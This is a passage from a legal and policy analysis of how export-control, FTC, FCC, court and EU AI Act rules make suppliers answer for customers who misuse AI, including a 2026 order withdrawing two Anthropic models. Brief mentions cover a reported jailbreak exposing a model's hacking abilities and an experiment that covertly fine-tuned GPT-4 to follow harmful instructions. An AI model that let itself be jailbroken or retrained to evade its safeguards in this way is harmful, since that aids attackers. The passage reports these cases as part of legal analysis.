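Under BIS's *Part 764*, a company that discovers and reports its own violation can receive a lighter penalty, but deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation counts against it. The company gets credit only if BIS receives the information before any American agency has learned much the same thing from another source and begun to investigate. Senior management must also have authorised the disclosure.

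For a serious violation, the company notifies BIS as soon as possible and normally has 180 days to submit a full account. It can report minor mistakes in a short form and combine those from the same quarter. BIS decides how much weight to give a disclosure and can still refer the case to prosecutors.

According to the law firm Steptoe, an earlier version of the policy, BIS's 2016 guidance, set the starting penalty for a disclosed violation that was not egregious at half the value of the transaction, up to $125,000. For a company that reported such a violation on a $60,000 sale, the penalty would have started at $30,000. A revision in September 2024 made disclosure easier and tied penalties more closely to the value of the transaction and the circumstances of the violation, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

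Cadence did not disclose its violations voluntarily. It cooperated later, but the Justice Department gave it only partial credit because it had not volunteered relevant communications or arranged interviews with some staff in China. Its criminal fine was 20% below the statutory maximum.

A supplier that looks for violations may find evidence that can be used against it. Lower penalties for companies that report their own violations make looking less risky, and a penalty for silence discourages them from withholding what they find. But although anyone may report another company's violations to BIS, doing so doesn't earn the credit given for self-reporting. An AI law would need to extend that credit to providers that report their deployers, since a provider will often discover a deployer's offence before it has committed one of its own.

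### AI chips and cloud computing

Sellers of AI chips face a different problem from Seagate or Cadence, because the buyer may look legitimate. A company can buy chips for an approved destination and then send them on to a prohibited one, a practice called "diversion". BIS's red flags include a distributor ordering advanced computing goods when the final user is unknown. In May 2025 BIS added guidance on AI chips, which warned sellers about data centres that could not show they had the power or cooling to run the chips they had ordered.

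In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme that used false shipping papers to send at least $160 million of Nvidia's AI chips to China and other prohibited destinations. Prosecutors did not charge Nvidia, and a manufacturer deceived by its buyers would not normally be liable under a knowledge standard.

Better information could help sellers detect diversion they would not otherwise suspect. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location and sellers to report credible signs of diversion. This would help manufacturers see where their chips go after the first sale. A model provider can already monitor how its model is used if it runs the model on its own servers, but it loses that ability if it releases open weights.

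A Chinese company can also rent chips in somebody else's data centre instead of smuggling them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was a direct precedent for know-your-customer checks on AI deployers. It had not become a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the reporting requirement.

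BIS took a related approach to cloud companies by issuing a red flag. If a company provides computing power to help train a powerful model for a customer headquartered outside a list of approved countries, it should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If the customer then exports the model without a required licence, the cloud company may have aided the violation. This is a form of tiered liability for a supplier to the AI industry. The red flag has little practical effect because it depends on controls on model weights that the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

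Congress has also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over a network, even if nothing physically leaves the country. The bill was still pending on 30 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, but the Commerce Department had already acted as though it had this power.

### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

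On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

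The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that researchers had found one that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, saying the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known and apparently simple, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. At a congressional hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). It is unclear from the published accounts who was right.

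BIS often uses letters of this kind to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to chip companies about specific customers. The Anthropic directive was new in that it covered every foreigner in the world and treated use of a model through an API as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

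The government relaxed the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access by 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models for testing, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

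The order restricted supply and did not punish Anthropic for a customer's wrongdoing. Commerce imposed no fine and did not need to show that any user had broken the law. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The order is therefore more like a licensing decision than the penalties on Seagate and Cadence.

Some critics think the government has in effect created a licensing system. An executive order on 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic turned the voluntary system into an implicit threat. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Kessler told Congress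 that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. The administration has not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. Those protections would also help in a penalty scheme. Seagate and Cadence could read the rules they had broken and the charges against them. But the order Anthropic received gave no specific details of the danger, so other providers could not learn from it what to prevent.

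### Diversion and refusal

The penalty cases show that export controls can be used to penalise sellers that knowingly supply a prohibited customer. They are much weaker evidence of how much diversion the controls prevent, because they include only the sellers that BIS caught. A front company that is not on BIS's list and gives plausible answers may raise no red flag. The government is partly responsible for keeping that list up to date, and as of July 2026 BIS had not added anyone to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites.

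Sellers may respond to the risk of punishment by refusing more customers than the law requires. Suppose a laser order worth $5,000 would earn the manufacturer $500, but resolving a red flag would cost $800 in staff time. The manufacturer will refuse the order even if it thinks the customer is probably honest. If many orders from one country raise red flags, it may stop selling there. AI customers are especially vulnerable to such refusals, because many accounts are worth too little to justify an investigation, and some providers already refuse whole countries.

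The conduct of Seagate's competitors is weak evidence of such over-exclusion, because they stopped selling to one blacklisted company, roughly as BIS wanted, rather than to the whole Chinese market. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is stronger evidence, though it followed a direct order rather than the threat of a penalty. Commerce had restricted access only for foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

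Identity checks might have let many honest customers keep access here, though they are usually an obstacle to such customers. The first customers to get Mythos 5 back were organisations that Anthropic and the government could identify.

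## American agencies and courts on suppliers whose customers broke the law

Congress is still debating bills on AI liability, so American agencies and courts have applied older laws to companies whose customers misuse AI. Three cases involve companies in a position close to a model provider's: the maker of a writing tool, a phone carrier and Google. All three cases settled, so the legal theories behind them remain largely untested.

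### Rytr and the fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In September 2024 it charged Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, such as drafting emails and blog posts. One function wrote testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review in which a delighted owner described a dog that was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

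Rytr sold a finished product, so it was closer to a deployer than to a foundation model provider, and the people who might break the law were its end users. But like a provider, it ran the service on its own systems and kept records. Its records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about 53 an hour. On Rytr's unlimited plan, at $29 a month, each review would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

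The FTC alleged that Rytr had given subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and that offering a tool for generating reviews was an unfair practice because the tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

The means-and-instrumentalities theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, so the manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court still held it responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the theory against companies that made punch boards for illegal lotteries, and against organisers of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales pitches for their recruits to repeat.

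Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the older cases involved products with no honest use, or false statements by the supplier itself. Rytr's tool could help somebody write an honest review. If the possibility of misuse were enough, Ferguson wrote, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law too. For products with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would hold the supplier liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that its customer would use the product to break the law. In a 1963 case, for example, a court held the Waltham Watch Company liable because it knew a clock seller was using its famous name to mislead buyers and did nothing.

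Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, pointed out that the FTC had not identified a single review that anyone had posted. She also thought inaccurate drafts could be useful, since a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind the owner that the shampoo had actually made it worse. Finally, she objected to the use of settlements because they let an agency advance a theory that a court might reject, while other companies change their behaviour for fear of being next.

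The majority replied to such criticism when it made the order final in December. The FTC (2024) described the case as narrow, based on how little the user had to type and how many reviews some subscribers had produced, and said that not every review generator was illegal. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the order, arguing that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that facilitate such reviews, face too few consequences.

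The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to add to the ban a requirement that Rytr restrict its output when a prompt was clearly meant for producing reviews in bulk. The FTC declined because it considered the ban broad enough. Without the ban, this restriction would have stopped the subscribers who caused most of the concern while still letting people use the tool for an occasional honest review.

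A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the Trump administration had told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency cancelled the settlement with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. It recognises three situations in which the theory may apply:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that a seller uses on consumers.
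- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The order acknowledges that some subscribers generated thousands of reviews, but finds that the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had published them.

The dissenters were right that the FTC condemned the whole function when its best evidence concerned a few subscribers. But the comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write. Even Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the bulk reviews seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had accused Rytr only of continuing to serve the subscriber who generated the handbag reviews. It would still have had to show that Rytr's staff noticed, or should have noticed, how many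 reviews that subscriber was generating.

The case also did not settle whether an AI-generated review is Rytr's statement or the user's. If it is Rytr's, the company resembles the pyramid organiser who writes the false pitch. Holyoak thought it was the user's, because the user chose the tone and decided whether to post the draft. No court considered the question, and a future commission could take the opposite view.

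### The abandoned rule for suppliers of impersonators

The FTC had also tried to write the theory into a regulation. In 2022 it proposed a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which would also have prohibited supplying the means to do so. The supplier provision had no knowledge requirement, and many commenters warned that it could make innocent suppliers strictly liable. The FTC left the provision out of the final rule in March 2024 and proposed a new version covering suppliers that knew or had reason to know that their goods or services would be used for unlawful impersonation.

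A regulation would have made the theory much more powerful. When a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency can go straight to federal court for civil penalties and compensation for victims. When the company has broken only Section 5, the agency generally has to win an administrative case before it can sue in court to get money for consumers.

*Comments of Public Knowledge and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024) supported the new provision but asked for more specific wording. Technology trade groups questioned whether the provision would require companies to police misuse of their products, and whether it would discourage useful products that fraudsters could also exploit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that the change would create no compliance costs.

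The FTC reasoned that suppliers would have no new duties because Section 5 already prohibited the conduct. That leaves out the effect of larger penalties. A supplier that could owe civil penalties for what it had "reason to know" would probably spend more on checking its customers, which was presumably part of the purpose.

In December 2024, the same month it made the Rytr order final, the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time", without explaining why. The decision came before the change of administration, so the Trump administration's friendlier attitude to AI companies cannot alone explain it.

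### What the FTC now requires a supplier to know

The current commission still uses the means-and-instrumentalities theory in its traditional form. In May 2026 it brought a case against CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms over a supposed AI tool that listened to conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleged that no such tool existed and that the companies were reselling email lists. It charged the smaller firms with giving CMG misleading marketing material to use on its customers. DLA Piper believes this was the first use of the theory since the FTC cancelled the Rytr order (*FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context*, 2026). The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

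The FTC's case against the payment processor Nuvei is more informative about suppliers that make no false statements themselves. The FTC alleged that Nuvei processed more than $30 million for Reimage, a foreign technical support scam, even though Nuvei's underwriters had called the business "very bad". Nuvei's written policies prohibited taking such merchants, but the company allegedly ignored those policies when that was profitable. It agreed to pay $4.85 million to consumers, follow strict screening and monitoring requirements, and stop serving some kinds of merchant.

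In *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Ferguson and Meador (2026) use the case to announce a general position. They accept that the FTC can do little to deter scammers thousands of miles away, which is the usual reason for turning to a gatekeeper. But they reject strict liability, because any processor that accepts unproven merchants will eventually serve a fraudulent one. If that alone broke the law, processors would have to turn away start-ups and other legitimate businesses. Hamdani had much the same worry about internet hosts.

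The FTC will therefore have to prove that a processor knew, should have known or consciously avoided knowing that a merchant was breaking the law. "Should have known" makes this standard considerably stricter on processors than one requiring actual knowledge. Ferguson and Meador would treat a processor as knowing whatever the checks required by card networks would have revealed, even if it skipped them.

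It is harder to say what an AI provider "should have known" than what a payment processor should have, because no equivalent of the card networks has set a standard for checking deployers. The FTC might use a provider's own usage policy as the standard, since it already treats a payment processor's disregard of its own written policies as evidence of unfairness. Providers might respond by writing weaker policies.

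Ferguson has not become more lenient towards companies that use AI themselves. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that in September 2026 Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, because this could help companies avoid responsibility for what they had told a tool to do. In a dispute over a deployer's product, that argument applies mainly to the deployer, which gives the instructions.

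### Lingo Telecom and the imitation of President Biden

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant Steve Kramer had arranged the calls. The caller ID falsely showed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

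Lingo Telecom carried the calls onto the phone network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, requires carriers to attach a digital signature that indicates how much they know about the origin of a call. There are three levels:

| Level | What the carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer is entitled to use the number shown |
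| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer is entitled to use the number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network |

Other carriers use these ratings to help decide whether to block a call or label it suspicious. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls an A, relying on a general assurance from its customer, a calling company working for Kramer. Wedbush had similarly relied on assurances about its customers' trading controls.

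The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty. Lingo accused the agency of trying to impose new rules retroactively, but settled for $1 million in August 2024. It also agreed to give a call an A-level attestation only when it had supplied the caller's number itself, and to check the identity of its customers and the carriers that send it calls. Because Lingo settled, no court decided how much checking the original rule had required.

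In September the FCC fined Kramer, who arranged the calls, $6 million. Lingo, the carrier, paid $1 million, and one would expect a supplier to owe much less than the wrongdoer. But Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The government may end up collecting less from him than from Lingo.

The FCC penalised Lingo for vouching for the calls, and the signature rule did not require it to refuse them. If Lingo had honestly rated the calls B or C, it would have complied with that rule and warned other carriers. A duty to rate calls honestly is less likely to shut out lawful customers than a penalty for every bad call, because a carrier that is unsure about a customer can say so and still provide the service. An AI provider could similarly tell a cloud reseller or an app store how thoroughly it had checked a deployer,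 though this would help only if someone used the information.

ElevenLabs, the company in this case that most resembled a model provider, paid no penalty. A magician named Paul Carpenter told NBC News that he had used its AI voice generation software to make the recording for Kramer. The FCC's caller-verification rules apply to phone companies, so they gave the agency no basis for penalising ElevenLabs.

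### Google and Character.AI

The lawsuit against Google concerned a supplier with much closer ties to its customer, Character.AI, a company that runs an app in which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

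Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that the app relied on technology developed at Google and ran on Google's cloud. Google responded that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had never designed or managed the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including two theories against Google. One treated Google as the maker of a component, like a company that supplies brakes to a car manufacturer. Under American product liability law, a component maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially helps build it into a product and that integration makes the product defective. The other was that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing by providing computing services while knowing the dangers. Garcia pointed to concerns that Google's researchers had raised about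 such chatbots.

The judge ruled before any evidence had been tested, as in the Harrington spoofing case, so the ruling established only that the claims were legally possible. She also declined for the time being to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Ferguson had raised a similar constitutional objection in the Rytr case, arguing that the FTC was penalising a tool that helps people speak.

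Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether Google's technology was a component of the app, or whether Google knew enough to have aided any wrongdoing.

The ruling is a poor guide to the ordinary case, in which a provider sells the same API access to thousands of deployers, has no part in designing their products, and does little to integrate its model into any one of them. The component theory would be more threatening to a provider that sends engineers to help a large deployer build its application. A provider worried about liability might stop giving deployers advice that would make their products safer.

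### Taamneh and the test for aiding a wrong

Two years before the Character.AI ruling, the Supreme Court made some claims of assistance harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. The law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist act. The companies knew that ISIS used their platforms, and the family argued that they had done too little to remove the group.

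The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that to aid a wrong, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in it and help it succeed. Courts consider knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant that gives a great deal of help may be liable with less proof of what it knew, and vice versa. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family could show little connection between the platforms' services and the attack. The Court also found no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service illicitly.

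The Court suggested that a supplier might still be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group would amount to aiding the group. Lawyers could argue that a model with strong hacking abilities is that dangerous, but the argument would be much weaker for a model that writes sales messages.

### Cox and customers known to break the law

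*Taamneh* left open how much it matters if a supplier knows exactly which customers are breaking the law. That was the issue in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox disconnected very few of them, and in 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. It held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. The record companies could prove intent only by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement. Cox was therefore not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

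In an earlier copyright case, in 1984, the Supreme Court cleared Sony because its Betamax video recorder had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that had promoted its software for copyright infringement. Ferguson cited both cases in the Rytr dissent, but proposed a less demanding test for the FTC, under which "reason to know" could be enough.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability too much. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives internet companies a safe harbour if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. One of Sotomayor's concerns was that companies would have little need of the safe harbour if they faced no liability for serving those customers.

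### A provider that has been warned

Suppose the client in the earlier example sends the provider the sham adviser's name and the forged statements, and the provider keeps the account open for two more months. If the *Cox* test applied to fraud, the provider would almost certainly owe nothing. A general-purpose model is not tailored to investment fraud, and the provider has not encouraged it. The client's letter would prove that the provider knew about the fraud, but knowledge alone is not enough under *Cox*.

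But *Cox* interprets copyright law, and claims over investment fraud usually fall under state law. The traditional rule, which Ferguson quotes, makes a person liable if they know that someone else's conduct is wrongful and give it "substantial assistance or encouragement". Courts applying that rule may borrow from *Cox* but do not have to.

*Taamneh* is a closer precedent, and the client would have a better case than the family did. The letter identifies the wrongdoer and the fraud, and the model may be writing the messages that persuade people to pay. The provider would answer that one letter is only an accusation, and that it just failed to close an account it was treating like any other. The client's case would be much stronger with evidence like that in the Nuvei complaint, such as an email showing that staff agreed the adviser was a fraud but kept the account for the revenue.

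The FTC would probably have an easier task than the client. It could take the approach it uses with payment processors and argue that a reasonable provider would have investigated the letter and found the fraud, even if nobody at the company had read it. No court has yet endorsed that approach or extended it to AI.

These standards give the provider conflicting incentives. In a private lawsuit, the client could use an investigation that confirmed the fraud to prove that the provider knew about it, unless the provider then closed the account. But leaving the letter unopened would not be a defence against the FTC. A provider that investigates promptly and acts on what it finds should be reasonably safe under either standard, though small accounts may not be worth the cost of investigating.

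## How European law divides responsibility along the AI supply chain

The European Union has written a law specifically for AI suppliers, while American agencies and courts have had to apply older laws to them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, gives each company in the supply chain its own duties and penalises it for breaching them, not for a customer's breach. Compensation for victims comes from other laws, mainly a revised directive on defective products, which can require a model provider to pay for an injury that happened through another company's product.

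### Three roles

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system when somebody adds the parts that let people use it, such as a chat window. Three kinds of company have duties:

- The provider of a general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a foundation model) develops the model and puts it on the market.
- The provider of an AI system builds a product, often on another company's model.
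- The deployer uses a system in its own work.

A software company that builds a recruitment tool on a purchased model is therefore a system provider, and the employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The sham investment adviser is both, because it built its assistant and runs it on its own website.

The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Investment advice is not on the list, so although the adviser's assistant would have to make clear to clients that they were dealing with AI, the Act would add little else to the ordinary law of fraud.

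### What a model provider owes

Article 53 requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. That information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how to integrate it. The provider must also keep technical documentation for regulators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 53 does not require the provider to find out who its customers are or what they are doing.

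Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that every such provider must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider cannot assess these risks without considering how customers might misuse its model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the code's suggested safeguards include access controls and staged release. But the Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm, so one fraudulent adviser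 would probably not qualify.

According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, providers may rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not a complete safe harbour. This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who also describe the code as giving a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume a company that follows it is complying with the law.

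### Fines for the provider's own breaches

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out when the Commission can fine a model provider. The provider must have intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, failed to supply information or access to the model, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting the fine.

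These grounds do not include a deployer's violation. If the sham adviser used a model to steal €500,000, the Commission could not fine the provider for the theft. It could fine the provider for neglecting its own duties, even if no customer had done anything wrong. The American rule for brokers is similar, but it requires precautions against customers' conduct, while most of the European duties concern the model itself.

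The July amendments come closer to penalising a supplier for other people's misuse. They ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for that purpose.

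If teenagers repeatedly use a photo-editing app to make fake nude pictures of classmates, the app's maker could be breaking the law even if it never wanted such customers. It could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, the highest penalty in the AI Act. The standard for liability is close to negligence, and the safeguards suggested in the preamble include refusal training, filters and abuse detection.

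The ban applies to systems, so a company that supplies only the underlying model may fall outside it. A filter can often recognise the kind of output the ban covers, unlike a false claim about a fund's returns. However, a picture does not show whether its subject consented.

### When a customer takes over the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it did not build if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few job applicants. In their view, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

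The original system provider is then no longer responsible as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union specified in July that this help includes technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. A company that supplies a model for another provider's high-risk system must also make a written agreement with that provider about information and technical access. Under the amendments, breaching either duty can lead to a fine.

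The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. This gives it a reason to prohibit the use of its system for recruitment or credit scoring in its terms. An honest recruitment firm would then have to find another supplier or do without the help. A disclaimer alone may not keep the original system out of the high-risk category. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would require the provider to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

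Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the duty to make a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a company that releases open weights could sign an agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system on them.

### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 covers systems, so it does not settle when somebody who fine-tunes a model becomes a *model* provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

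Suppose a provider trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a bank fine-tunes it on its own documents using 10²². The threshold for becoming a model provider here is 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times what the bank used, so the bank does not become one. A company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to retrain the same model would become a provider, but its duties would cover only its modification. It would document its own changes and training data, but not the model's whole history.

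Very few companies will cross this threshold. A study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Yet most of the improvements it examined raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model.

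Hacker and Holweg object that even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave dangerously. They would keep the one-third threshold, which the Commission had already proposed in a consultation, but add a basic assessment of the consequences. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually remain exempt, while fine-tuning on hate speech would make a company a provider however little computing power it used. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make a company a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might.

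Their test would cover the sham adviser if it trained away the model's refusals to forge statements using little compute, but the Commission's indicator would not. Calling a fraudster a "provider" would achieve little, though, because a fraudster would not write the required documentation. The difference between the two tests matters more for honest companies that accidentally weaken a safeguard.

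### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The July amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine model providers (Article 101) | 2 August 2026 |
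| Ban on systems that produce abusive sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the next year, the Commission can fine a model provider for failing to inform a recruitment software company, but the software company does not yet have to comply with the high-risk requirements that the information is partly meant to help it meet.

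### The case for acting through upstream providers

Since the one-third test exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model, regulators have to decide who should deal with the resulting risks. Williams and colleagues want regulators to act mainly through the original providers, or "upstream developers", by requiring them to consider how others might modify their models, identify the dangerous changes and take feasible precautions. These could include checking customers' identities, monitoring fine-tuning and leaving a margin of safety when assessing a model.

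One practical reason to keep some duties upstream is that a regulator could supervise a handful of large providers much more easily than all their customers. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Many providers already monitor customers and restrict some modifications, so a legal duty would mainly bring the others up to the same level. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, regulating only the downstream company can reduce safety, which also supports keeping some duties upstream.

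But Williams and colleagues raise serious objections to their own proposal. If the law bound only the original provider, a regulator might be unable to act directly against a company that had made a model dangerous. A provider could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do. Providers might also ban modifications altogether, which would hurt useful businesses and entrench the providers' power. Or they might store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring them.

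The precautions may not work well either. Many are impractical once a provider has released open weights. Even with a closed model, customers can hide what they are doing. In one experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions.

For these reasons, Williams and colleagues want evidence that modified models have caused actual harm before governments regulate downstream developers directly. They admit that verified examples are surprisingly scarce. The regulation would apply only to developers that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to think they had created an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

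The proposal concerns companies that modify models, not the many that use them unchanged. It would require precautions rather than hold the provider responsible for every failure, so it does not support making providers pay whenever a customer breaks the law.

### Compensation for defective software

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone, but some victims can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. European law therefore avoids much of the doubt that Choi described in American law.

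Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link.

However, the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the sham adviser's clients could not use it against the model provider or anyone else.

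### When a model is a defective component

Suppose a company builds a medical app on a foundation model, and the app recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. The app company is liable as the manufacturer if the app is defective. The model provider is also liable if the model is a defective component that made the app defective. The directive allows components to be intangible, so a model can count as one.

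A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking foreseeable use into account. This is difficult to apply to a model that somebody might use for birthday poems or for drug doses. Hacker and Holweg suggest asking whether the original model produces the same harmful output as the modified one. If the app company had fine-tuned the model, a court could put the same question to both versions 10,000 times:

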